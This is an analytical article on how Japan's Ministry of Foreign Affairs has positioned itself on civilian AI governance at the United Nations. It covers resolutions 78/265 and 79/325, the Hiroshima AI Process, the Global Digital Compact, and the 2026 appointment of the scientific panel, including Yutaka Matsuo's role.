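# Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs positions on AI at the United Nations

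## How Japan takes positions on AI at the United Nations

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents the country in United Nations discussions on how states and companies should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. Since then, the members have agreed on a digital compact, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Japan took part in all of these decisions. Its diplomats have called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", for discussions that include companies and researchers as well as governments, and for national rules that are compatible without being identical. Much of this position goes back to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies.

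### Who speaks for Japan

The speaker's rank varies with the occasion. Yamazaki (2024), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*, addressed the Security Council as Permanent Representative, the ambassador who heads Japan's mission in New York. Akahori (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi*, spoke at the launch of the global dialogue as Senior Deputy Minister, one of the highest posts open to a career official. The Ministry sent a politician, Yohei Onishi, to the dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Onishi was a parliamentary vice-minister, a post some way below the foreign minister, and he attended on behalf of the whole government, according to the Ministry's notice, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).

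Most of the Japanese government's AI expertise is outside the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper for the Japan programme of CSIS, a Washington think tank, found such expertise only in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry), and not much even there. The Cabinet Office, which writes government-wide strategy, borrows much of its staff from those two ministries. According to Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, the communications ministry drew up principles and the economy ministry turned them into guidance that companies could follow. The Digital Agency sets the terms on which government offices buy and use generative AI. Under the AI Promotion Act, in force since September 2025, the prime minister heads an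 AI strategic headquarters in the Cabinet Office.

The Ministry therefore often presents abroad work that other departments run. For example, when supporters of the Hiroshima AI Process first met in person, in Tokyo in February 2025, an official from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications chaired the meeting and the Foreign Ministry's vice-minister was one of several guests from across the government, according to the communications ministry's *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025).

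### What resolutions, votes and speeches reveal

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states. The UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss almost any international question, but the Assembly cannot oblige Japan to pass a law or a company to hold back a model. It has more power within the UN, where it approves the budget, creates new bodies and gives tasks to the Secretary-General. Resolution 78/265, the American-led text of March 2024, advises governments. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 had a more tangible effect because it set up the scientific panel and the dialogue.

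The Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. If no state objects when the presiding officer proposes adopting a draft, it passes, and the official record lists no individual positions. A government that dislikes a paragraph can stay silent or read out a reservation. Any member may instead request a recorded vote, which lists the states that voted yes, voted no or abstained. The draft passes if it has a majority of the yes and no votes, or two thirds on questions that the Charter treats as important. A recorded vote is about the clearest evidence of a state's position that the UN produces, although it doesn't show why a state voted yes.

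There is no such list for the main AI resolutions of 2024 and 2025. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says on its page *AI Diplomacy* that resolutions 78/265 and 79/325 were adopted by consensus, as was a July 2024 resolution on helping countries build AI skills and capacity. Adoption by consensus shows only that Japan did not block these resolutions.

Co-sponsorship is further evidence of a country's position, because a co-sponsor publicly accepts a draft before adoption, when it could have waited. How much it shows depends on who else co-sponsors. By the Ministry's count, 123 countries co-sponsored resolution 78/265 and 145 co-sponsored the capacity-building text, which China had promoted. The G7 members and China are on both lists. Japan evidently found both texts acceptable, but the lists alone don't show which one it preferred or what it had tried to change during negotiations.

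The Ministry alone controls the wording of its speeches, so they are the best guide to what Japan wants other governments to notice, but they take almost no effort to give. A speech carries more weight when a more senior official repeats its message or when it includes a figure that someone can check later. In Geneva, Onishi announced that Japan would host an AI summit at the earliest opportunity. Four months later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi repeated the aim at a non-UN meeting on AI security, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Akahori gave a checkable figure when he mentioned a Japanese policy to support the training of 30,000 AI professionals in Africa.

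Japan's speeches also distinguish civilian AI from military AI. Yamazaki's Security Council address covered them in separate parts, with Resolution 78/265 and the Hiroshima AI Process in the civilian part. For military AI, Yamazaki pointed to separate international initiatives, and for lethal autonomous weapons, to an existing group of government experts. When Japan talks about "AI governance" at the UN, it therefore usually means civilian AI.

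### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, to work out a common approach to generative AI. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Under the principles, developers should look for and reduce risks before and after release, report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, secure their systems against intruders, and help users recognise AI-made content where technically feasible. The code covers the same points in more detail. In December 2023 the G7 combined these texts into a package with an OECD report on generative AI, a version of the principles for everyone who works with AI, and a programme of joint projects. *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), a chapter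 of the annual white paper from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls the package the first international policy framework for advanced AI.

The code is voluntary, and no authority inspects or fines developers. The closest thing to a check is a reporting framework, in operation since February 2025, in which developers fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, answered in the first round in April 2025. By February 2026 the number had reached 25, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). Participation has grown slowly, and because developers describe their own conduct, the framework provides more transparency than enforcement.

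Governments outside the G7 take part through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched at the OECD in Paris on 2 May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, the European Union. The member list that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) includes all 27 EU members, the United States, India and Indonesia, but not China or Russia. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members. The group's action plan of March 2026 gives the latest exact count, 66 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). In July, Onishi put the number at "approximately 70" in *Statement made by Parliamentary Vice-Minister Yohei Onishi*. Even 70 would be only a little over a third of the UN's members.

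Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. Members support "the spirit" of the Process, and the group's action plan consists of workshops, seminars, training courses and shared web pages that some members and partner organisations have offered to run. Onishi went further in Geneva, saying that the members had "endorsed these principles", but the group's own wording is a safer guide to what they agreed to.

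Yamazaki, Akahori and Onishi all mentioned the Process in speeches spanning nineteen months, partly to claim credit for Japan. Onishi presented it as proof of Japan's leadership, saying it had produced the first international norms for advanced AI. The word "advanced" matters because the OECD and the G20 had both agreed on general AI principles in 2019. Akahori told the UN that Japan meant to build on the Process in its work there.

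CSIS offers a less flattering and probably deeper explanation. Japan recognises that it cannot set standards through market weight, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the European Union does. It can instead get others to agree on a few core principles that every system can share, and the Process is its best tool for that. Eurasia Group analyst David Boling took a similar view when the Friends Group launched. According to GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, he saw the Process as a rather incremental attempt at global regulation and a sign that Japan wants to influence how other countries regulate AI.

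The Process also matches what Japan does at home. The AI Promotion Act contains no penalties. Yoshinaga explains that the government expects guidelines to work without them because Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance, partly from fear for their reputation and partly because ignoring it could bring stricter rules later. It is much less certain that developers in other countries would do the same. Yoshinaga concedes that the model depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail. Because Japan regulates this way, it has little reason for now to ask the UN for binding rules, and it can point to the Process as a finished example of the alternative. The Friends Group also helps Japan answer the objection that seven rich countries and the EU wrote the text.

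### The recurring terms

A discussion is *multi-stakeholder* when companies, researchers, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments. In a purely intergovernmental discussion, only states negotiate and decide. The term "multi-stakeholder" does not specify how much say the non-governmental participants have. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that all sides talk on an equal footing at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy. The Forum takes no binding decisions, which makes it easier to treat participants equally. Japan hosted it in Kyoto in October 2023, with more than 6,000 people on site, and Kishida publicly committed the country to the multi-stakeholder approach. On cybersecurity, the ministry argues that governments cannot secure the internet without private companies, academics and civil society, because these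 groups use it and manage its networks. The Hiroshima AI Process combines both approaches. Governments wrote the texts and make up the Friends Group, while companies and international organisations belong to a separate Partners' Community, which had 38 members in March 2026.

*Human-centric AI* and *human security* sound alike and often appear close together in Japanese speeches. Human-centric AI is a standard for the technology and its use. In Japan the phrase comes from the Cabinet Office's 2019 "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI". The first of its seven principles, in Yoshinaga's summary, is that the use of AI must not infringe the human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Human security is a much older idea that is not specific to AI and has long been part of Japanese diplomacy. It holds that policy should protect and empower individual people as well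 as states. In 2012 the General Assembly agreed on a common understanding of it, which refers to people's survival, livelihood and dignity. A diagnostic program that respects patients' privacy and leaves the decision to a doctor can be human-centric and still do nothing for the human security of people in a district with no clinic or electricity. This is why Japan's speakers tend to mention human security near the digital divide. Yamazaki named it, along with the rule of law, as a foundation for responsible AI, then turned immediately to countries at risk of being left behind.

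Japan uses *interoperability* in AI governance to mean that different countries' AI rules can work together without being identical. For example, if a developer tests a model for dangerous failures and writes up the results, regulators in two countries could both accept that document, even if one has a binding statute and the other only guidelines. Achieving this requires comparing existing frameworks. The Friends Group's plan for 2026 includes a study in which volunteers compare the Hiroshima texts with their own frameworks, and Singapore is to extend a similar comparison with the AI guide of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Yoshinaga calls the long-term aim incremental convergence, in which national systems gradually move closer together through shared principles, and considers binding global rules unlikely because legal traditions and capacities differ so much. Prime Minister Takaichi (2026),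 in *高市総理メッセージ*, told the Friends Group that its members should share an interoperable AI "ecosystem" while keeping the risks to a minimum.

### Chronology

- 21 March 2024: the General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265.
- 22 September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: the General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
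- 6–7 July 2026: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for the first time, in Geneva.

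## The resolution and the compact that Japan endorsed in 2024

President Joe Biden used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the title of an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the United States carried it over into General Assembly resolution 78/265, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law. The G7 leaders issued their statement on the Hiroshima AI Process on the same day as Biden's order, and Japanese diplomats use the same three words to describe the aim of that Process. Japan could therefore support the American text without changing its own wording.

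### What resolution 78/265 asks for

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the draft that the Assembly adopted, uses "safe, secure and trustworthy" to describe systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible, that preserve privacy and serve sustainable development, and that fully respect human rights and international law. It does not define the three words separately or set a test or threshold, so two governments could disagree about whether a particular chatbot is trustworthy and both quote the resolution in their support.

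The same passage restricts the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". The resolution covers these systems from the first design work until they are taken out of service. It applies to a hospital's diagnostic program or a tax office's fraud detector, but not to an army's targeting software.

The Assembly mostly "encourages" governments to act in line with their national policies, and it lists seventeen kinds of measure. For example, governments should promote testing AI systems for risks before release, and ways for users and outsiders to report faults and misuse afterwards. Labels or watermarks should help people recognise AI-made content where technically feasible. People affected by automated decisions should get notice and an explanation, and in some cases human review or redress. Other measures cover copyright, biased training data, linguistic diversity and jobs. The provisions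 on testing, incidents and labelling closely resemble those in the Hiroshima code of conduct, although the code is for companies rather than governments.

In the resolution's firmest passage, the Assembly calls on all member states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Each government still judges its own systems, because the resolution doesn't give that job to anyone else.

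Development takes up at least as much of the text as safety. The Assembly resolves in the first operative paragraph to close the gaps in access to AI and other digital technology, both between and within countries. It then asks governments to help developing countries with internet connections, training, research funding, technology transfer and finance. The purpose is to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets for poverty, health, education and other matters. The resolution specifies no sums of money, and it calls for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly that the United States took this phrase to mean that transfers would be voluntary, according to the official record (UN General Assembly, *63rd plenary meeting*, 2024).

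In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2024) objected that the resolution frames AI development too positively and doesn't sufficiently recognise the risks. The wording partly supports this criticism. The resolution includes discrimination, false information, breaches of privacy, accidents and malicious use among the risks, but doesn't mention people losing control of very capable systems.

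*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* points out that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules, starts no work on a treaty and proposes no international body. This was not much of a drawback for Japan, which relies on voluntary guidelines at home.

### An early co-sponsor

Japan co-sponsored the draft resolution before most other states did. On 14 March 2024, the United States issued a joint statement with 54 co-sponsors, urging the remaining UN members to join them. The *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), includes Japan in its list. Japan is also among the 55 sponsors named on the draft itself, document A/78/L.49. The draft is dated 11 March, which the think tank IISD mistakenly gives as the day of adoption.

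The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March. Thomas-Greenfield introduced it and said that the United States had consulted more than 120 countries. A UN official read out the names of the states that had become co-sponsors since the draft came out, including China and India. No state objected, and the text passed without a vote.

Mexico then tried to explain its position. The president of the Assembly refused, saying that members had already closed the item, and Mexico's delegate replied that the request had come in time. The record therefore contains no reservation from any state.

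In a statement the same day, Ambassador Yamazaki described Japan as one of the resolution's "first co-sponsors", of which there were 55. Yamazaki also said that Japan had been promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The Process is loosely connected to the resolution. Thomas-Greenfield named it and credited Japan with leading it, in a list that also included British, Indian, G20 and OECD initiatives. None of these appears in the resolution, whose preamble refers only to work inside the UN system.

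On development, Yamazaki said that AI could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals "when risks are properly addressed", and hoped that the resolution would help to close the digital divide. This is a fair summary of the resolution, which included no money or timetable and so gave little basis for more than hope.

Yamazaki's boldest claim was that the resolution would be a "sound foundation" for international frameworks on AI governance. It could be one only in the limited sense of giving later negotiators language that everyone had already accepted. The ambassador expected it to do this, saying it would provide "important inputs" to the Global Digital Compact, to the Pact for the Future (the wider political declaration that leaders were due to adopt in September) and to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. In the resolution itself, the Assembly only looks forward to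 the development of a compact.

Yamazaki was soon proved right about the Compact. Chola Milambo of Zambia, one of the two ambassadors in charge of the negotiations, presented a first draft on 5 April. He said its proposals on AI took up priorities from the resolution, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). At the same meeting, the group of French-speaking countries asked for stronger provisions on linguistic diversity, based on the resolution's wording. The transcript is machine-made and has some obvious errors, but several speakers referred to the resolution in similar terms.

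### What the signature shows

Only 70 UN members, including Russia, Iran and Mexico, did not co-sponsor the resolution, so co-sponsoring it did little to set Japan apart. It also did not require Japan to change any law or policy, and carried no risk of ending up on the losing side.

Comparing the American resolution with China's shows that the order in which states signed is more informative than the final total. China's resolution, on AI capacity-building, passed on 1 July 2024, and Japan was a late co-sponsor. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024) lists the 28 states that first submitted the text, which include Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela but no G7 country. All seven G7 members signed afterwards. Similarly, China was not among the first 55 sponsors of the American draft in March but joined before adoption.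 Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both opening lists.

Japan thus supported the American resolution first and later the Chinese one as well. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese text largely symbolic and described it as the latest round in a contest between Beijing and Washington. In ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador described the American resolution as "more general" and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building. Once the United States had decided to sign, Japan had little reason to refuse, since refusing would have looked like opposition to helping poorer countries, a goal Japan had just endorsed in resolution 78/265.

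### Civilian and military AI before the Security Council

On 19 December 2024, at a Security Council briefing chaired by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Yamazaki said that Resolution 78/265 had been "a major step forward" and that the Compact would serve as "a policy guideline for future efforts". Both descriptions are modest, and they are accurate because neither text is binding.

Yamazaki kept to the resolution's limit by describing civilian and military AI in different terms. The ambassador said civilian AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and that it needed more global discussion and interoperable rules. For military AI, Yamazaki spoke of "responsible use", with suitable measures throughout a system's life, human-centred principles and respect for international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. Japan supported two initiatives on military AI outside the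 UN, the REAIM conferences and a political declaration that the United States had drafted.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* reports that 54 countries backed that declaration as of October 2024. That is less than half the number that sponsored resolution 78/265, which suggests why the resolution's drafters left military systems out. Including them would probably have made consensus much harder to reach.

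At the General Assembly in September 2024, Japan stressed the importance of international rule-making on lethal autonomous weapons that balances humanitarian and security concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Days 4 and 5 of UNGA79*. On civilian AI, it spoke of cooperation rather than rule-making and offered to contribute through initiatives such as the Hiroshima AI Process.

The boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to draw in practice. Early in the December address, Yamazaki warned that misuse of AI could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. A language model that writes false news reports is civilian technology, so it falls under resolution 78/265, but a government could use it to inflame a conflict. Yamazaki seems to have allowed for this overlap. He ended the address by calling on the Security Council to consider systematically how scientific and technological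 developments affect peace and security, and did not limit this to military technology.

### Japan in the negotiations on the Compact

Japan did not ask for anything on AI at UN members' first consultation on the Compact, held on 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Yamanaka (2023), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMANAKA Osamu*, made three other requests. Japan wanted the Compact to build on earlier work, including the Secretary-General's roadmap on digital cooperation and the Internet Governance Forum, which Japan was about to host. It wanted negotiators to map what the UN system was already doing and draw on the expertise of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications. It also wanted human rights to apply online as they do offline.

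Japan's written submission, *Contribution of Japan for the Global Digital Compact*, has a separate section on AI. The paper is undated, but it mentions the launch of the Hiroshima AI Process and refers to the Kyoto forum as a future event, which places it between May and October 2023. It describes two directions in AI governance, one towards legally binding regulation and one towards a non-regulatory approach. Japan did not formally choose between them, but its preference for the second is fairly clear, because the paper stresses innovation, calls the OECD's AI principles a reliable foundation and recommends interoperability between different frameworks. Japan also offered the Hiroshima AI Process, which had only just begun, as a contribution to the global discussion.

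Japan returned to this offer on 29 February 2024. It wanted AI governance to build on and reflect the efforts of various actors in the international community, according to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024). A longer account, Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), adds that Japan referred to the Hiroshima AI Process as a model. Software produced that account from the recording, and it carries a warning that it may be inaccurate, but the reference is plausible because it matches the written paper. By the same account, China also presented a model developed outside the UN for international discussions, its own Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023.

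Beyond setting out principles, the first full draft of the Compact proposed scientific assessments of AI, a global dialogue on governance, and a global fund for AI and other emerging technologies. According to the Digital Watch transcript, Japan replied on 5 April that members should first work out which existing institutions could carry out the commitments, and only then consider whether they needed new ones. Japan named the Internet Governance Forum and the ITU as bodies to use, and pointed to the UN's shortage of cash.

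The United States, the European Union and Switzerland also warned against duplication. Even the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, which spoke jointly with China, wanted new bodies only where they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements. But the G77 and China also wanted equal participation by all countries and a leading role for the UN in AI governance, and found the draft's proposals on AI a good basis for that. They rejected the repeated use of "voluntary" and "mutually agreed terms" to qualify technology transfer, the kind of wording that the United States had relied on in March. Japan made no comparable demand for UN leadership in its remarks that day, and said it would continue discussing AI in other forums, whose work should complement the Compact.

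Japan did not get its preferred sequence. In the Compact of September 2024, members committed to a new scientific panel and a new global dialogue on AI. Japan accepted the outcome without visible reluctance. Mikanagi (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro*, counted the two among the Compact's most important commitments and promised that Japan would engage actively. The earlier concern remained in a narrower form, as a proposal to hold the dialogue alongside an existing forum.

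### The "basic position" and the G7's texts

Mikanagi, Japan's deputy permanent representative, spoke on 17 January 2025 at a consultation on how to set up the panel and the dialogue. The statement began with a two-part "basic position" on carrying out the Compact. The first part was a commitment to human-centric AI through human-centric international cooperation. Mikanagi used the language of human security, saying that digital cooperation should "protect and empower all individuals" and that the ultimate aim was to protect human dignity.

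In the second part, Mikanagi said that because many different actors develop AI, governments can make it safe, secure and trustworthy only by working closely with them. He said that this view underpinned the Hiroshima AI Process and that Japan would "strive to advance synergies" between the Process and the Compact. Neither part mentioned the digital divide, technology transfer or finance, which took up much of resolution 78/265. Yamazaki had raised the digital divide and capacity-building in the Security Council a month before, so Japan had not dropped the subject, but it was evidently not Japan's first priority for implementation.

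Mikanagi did not explain what the synergies would consist of. Interoperable rules were probably part of it.

One objection is that most UN members had no part in writing the Hiroshima texts. The G77 and China did not criticise the texts by name in the 2024 consultations, but their demand for equal participation applies directly to the texts. A government that joins the discussion after the principles are finished can only accept or reject them, so it has much less influence than one that helped write them.

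Japan has better evidence of wide support for measures in the Hiroshima code in resolution 78/265 than in the Friends Group, which commits its members to little and which most UN members have not joined. Both the code and the resolution include testing before release, incident reporting and labelling of AI-made content. The resolution had 123 sponsors, after talks that the United States says involved more than 120 countries. China was a sponsor, as were 22 African states, only three of which were in the Friends Group in October 2025. These governments have not accepted the Hiroshima texts, but they sponsored several of the same measures in a resolution that the whole Assembly adopted.

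The objection is weaker still because the resolution repeatedly calls for "internationally interoperable" safeguards and standards while letting each country choose its own regulatory approach. Under that model, Ethiopia or Brazil would not need to adopt the Hiroshima code.

The objection still holds on two points. The G7 can revise its texts on its own, so other countries have no say in future changes even if they agree with the current content. The Hiroshima code sets standards for developers, so it has little to offer a government whose main problem is a lack of computing power, trained staff or reliable electricity. The new UN dialogue, which is open to every member state, addresses both points more directly than anything Japan could bring from Hiroshima.

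## An independent scientific panel on AI

In the Compact, UN members had agreed to create a scientific panel on AI but had not decided who would sit on it, who would choose them or what they could tell governments. At the January 2025 consultation, Mikanagi asked UN members to settle the Panel's mandate, length of term and terms of reference by consensus, after considering comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Mikanagi also said the Panel's purpose should be to inform governments and others of the latest scientific findings and technological developments, and that its members therefore had to be independent of both governments and the UN Secretariat, the staff who work for the Secretary-General.

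Mikanagi did not explain why a panel meant to inform governments should be independent, but the reason is easy to infer. A government won't rely on findings it suspects a rival's officials wrote, however good the science is.

### Independence from governments, the UN and companies

The main reason to keep governments out is to let scientists report evidence that a government would rather not hear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments help choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. This gives them a stake in the results, but each round of reports takes six to seven years, and the politics of climate change have made approval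 harder. Many findings about AI would be out of date long before such a round ended.

Oweke reports that the developing countries' bloc still argued for a light link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and for a larger government role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and Japan's request put it on their side. The developing countries' argument was reasonable because governments are more likely to use a report if the experts who write it understand their circumstances. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, later told the General Assembly that the Global South understands what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

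The case for independence from the UN concerns rivalry among its agencies. Several work on AI, and Oweke describes them as competing for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, sometimes by giving governments self-serving advice about the rules. An agency that steered the Panel's report could use it to argue for a bigger role. Governments therefore wanted the UN to handle logistics and leave the content to the experts. This is compatible with Japan's earlier wish to use existing bodies such as the ITU, since an agency can run a training programme without judging the evidence for it.

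Mikanagi did not mention independence from companies, although Oweke says governments widely agreed on it. Industry pays for much AI research, which draws the field towards commercial uses and away from the study of AI's effects on society. Four of the 40 members nevertheless work mainly for large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Companies know things about their newest models that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to include some of their scientists. Japan itself insists on working closely with developers, so it could hardly have asked for a ban on them.

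### What resolution 79/325 provides

Japan got the consensus it wanted on the Panel's terms when the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025, after half a year of drafting led by Costa Rica and Spain. The two countries published an outline in February, based on consultations with governments and other stakeholders, then a first draft in March and four revisions by mid-July, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). But Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and instead adopted a vague text that doesn't explain how the Panel should decide its working rules.

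The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members with three-year terms. They review existing research and produce one summary report a year, and can add shorter briefs on particular themes. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could report how often a safety test misses dangerous faults, but not tell governments to make the test compulsory. This rule meets Japan's request for a Panel that informs, and is stricter than Mikanagi's wording, which did not expressly rule out recommendations. The Panel covers only non-military AI, a distinction Japan also draws in its speeches.

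The panel is less independent of governments than Japan asked for. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, which limits any one government's influence. But the Secretary-General, who recommends the 40 names to the Assembly after an open call, has to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and the resolution doesn't bar serving government officials from membership.

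The rule for UN employees is stricter, as none can join, including staff of the Secretariat and of agencies such as the ITU. UN officials still had a large say in who did join. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates before he chose among them. UN staff also provide the Panel's secretariat.

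Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. Having such an interest does not disqualify them. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, although it calls for donations to the Panel to be made public. Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so most presumably keep their jobs and their ties to an employer.

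Oweke writes that the Global North as a whole resisted government influence. Many governments also wanted protection from the UN's own agencies, so it would be wrong to credit Japan with these rules.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly did not reach the same consensus on the Panel's members. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026 and said they would be independent of any government, company or institution, as CGTN (2026) reported. Eight days later, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list as a whole. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 (Paraguay and the United States), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

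The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected that the selection had taken place behind closed doors, that governments had too little time to find candidates, and that they and UN agencies were not consulted enough. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, includes the full speech.

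The resolution gives little support to the charge of overreach, because it allows the Panel only to summarise research, not to regulate. No state, including the United States, asked for a vote when the Assembly created the Panel in August. The complaint about the selection is stronger, because governments had only eight days to consider the names and could not vote on them individually. However, three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, so the process does not seem to have neglected UN agencies.

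Supporters mostly defended the selection and said little about the limits of the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and credited Guterres with trying to represent every region. The Group of 77 (2026) said it had "always emphasized" that the process should be transparent, inclusive and merit-based. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union, praised the list's balance and scientific credibility. Spain came closest to answering the Americans, arguing that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. The United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Those procedures would cover much of what the resolution had left out.

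Japan did not speak or join the EU's statement, which Australia, Canada and South Korea supported. It was the only G7 country that neither spoke nor joined a statement.

Japan probably voted yes. The UN's press release names all four states that voted no or abstained, and Japan is not one of them. But the totals account for only 121 of the 193 members, so Japan may not have voted. Newsday (2026) reported that American allies in "Europe, Asia and elsewhere" voted in favour, without listing them. The official record of the meeting should show how Japan voted. The United Nations' *Assemblée générale : 72e séance plénière, 80e session* (2026) lists that record as A/80/PV.72. A yes vote would have put Japan on the opposite side from the United States, although Japan had been among the first to co-sponsor the United States' own AI resolution.

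### Yutaka Matsuo

The Japanese member of the Panel is Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who specialises in deep learning. He also chairs the Cabinet Office's expert committee on AI strategy, according to the UN's biography. The Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory's *Members*, a page from his own research group, lists more government roles. He has chaired the AI Strategy Conference since 2023 and a study group on AI institutions since 2024. He joined a council on Japan's growth strategy in 2025 and a Cabinet Secretariat panel on national security in 2026. He is also an outside director of SoftBank Group and Panasonic Holdings.

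In Matsuo's favour, he is a government adviser, not an official, and his main post is at a university. Expert committees exist to tell ministers what their members think. Someone who knows how governments use evidence may also help to write a more useful report. Other Panel members have links to government too. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind was a member of the French Generative AI Commission, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. The 40 members agree their findings by consensus, which makes it hard for any one of them to skew the result.

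Matsuo may have to judge his own work. The Panel studies how countries govern AI, and he leads a committee that advises on the AI strategy of Japan, which relies on voluntary guidelines. If the evidence showed that such guidelines don't work, he would have a professional reason to doubt it. Ukraine raised a similar concern about Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian state-owned bank Sberbank who also chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission. It abstained on the whole list because it believed Neznamov's links with state institutions could affect his impartiality. Matsuo's case is milder because he doesn't work for a state-owned company, but anyone who accepts Ukraine's reasoning also has to ask whether his advisory role could affect his impartiality.

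Whether Matsuo meets Japan's standard depends on what "independent" means, which Mikanagi did not define. If it means taking no orders from a government, nothing suggests that Matsuo falls short. If it means having no part in shaping a government's policy, he and some of his colleagues fall short. The looser definition is more realistic, because governments tend to seek advice from the same leading experts that the UN wants, but it excludes very few people.

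Panel members' seats on company boards don't conflict with Japan's request, which covered only governments and the UN Secretariat. Those seats, especially the one at SoftBank, which invests heavily in AI, are harder to reconcile with Guterres's promise that members would be independent of any company.

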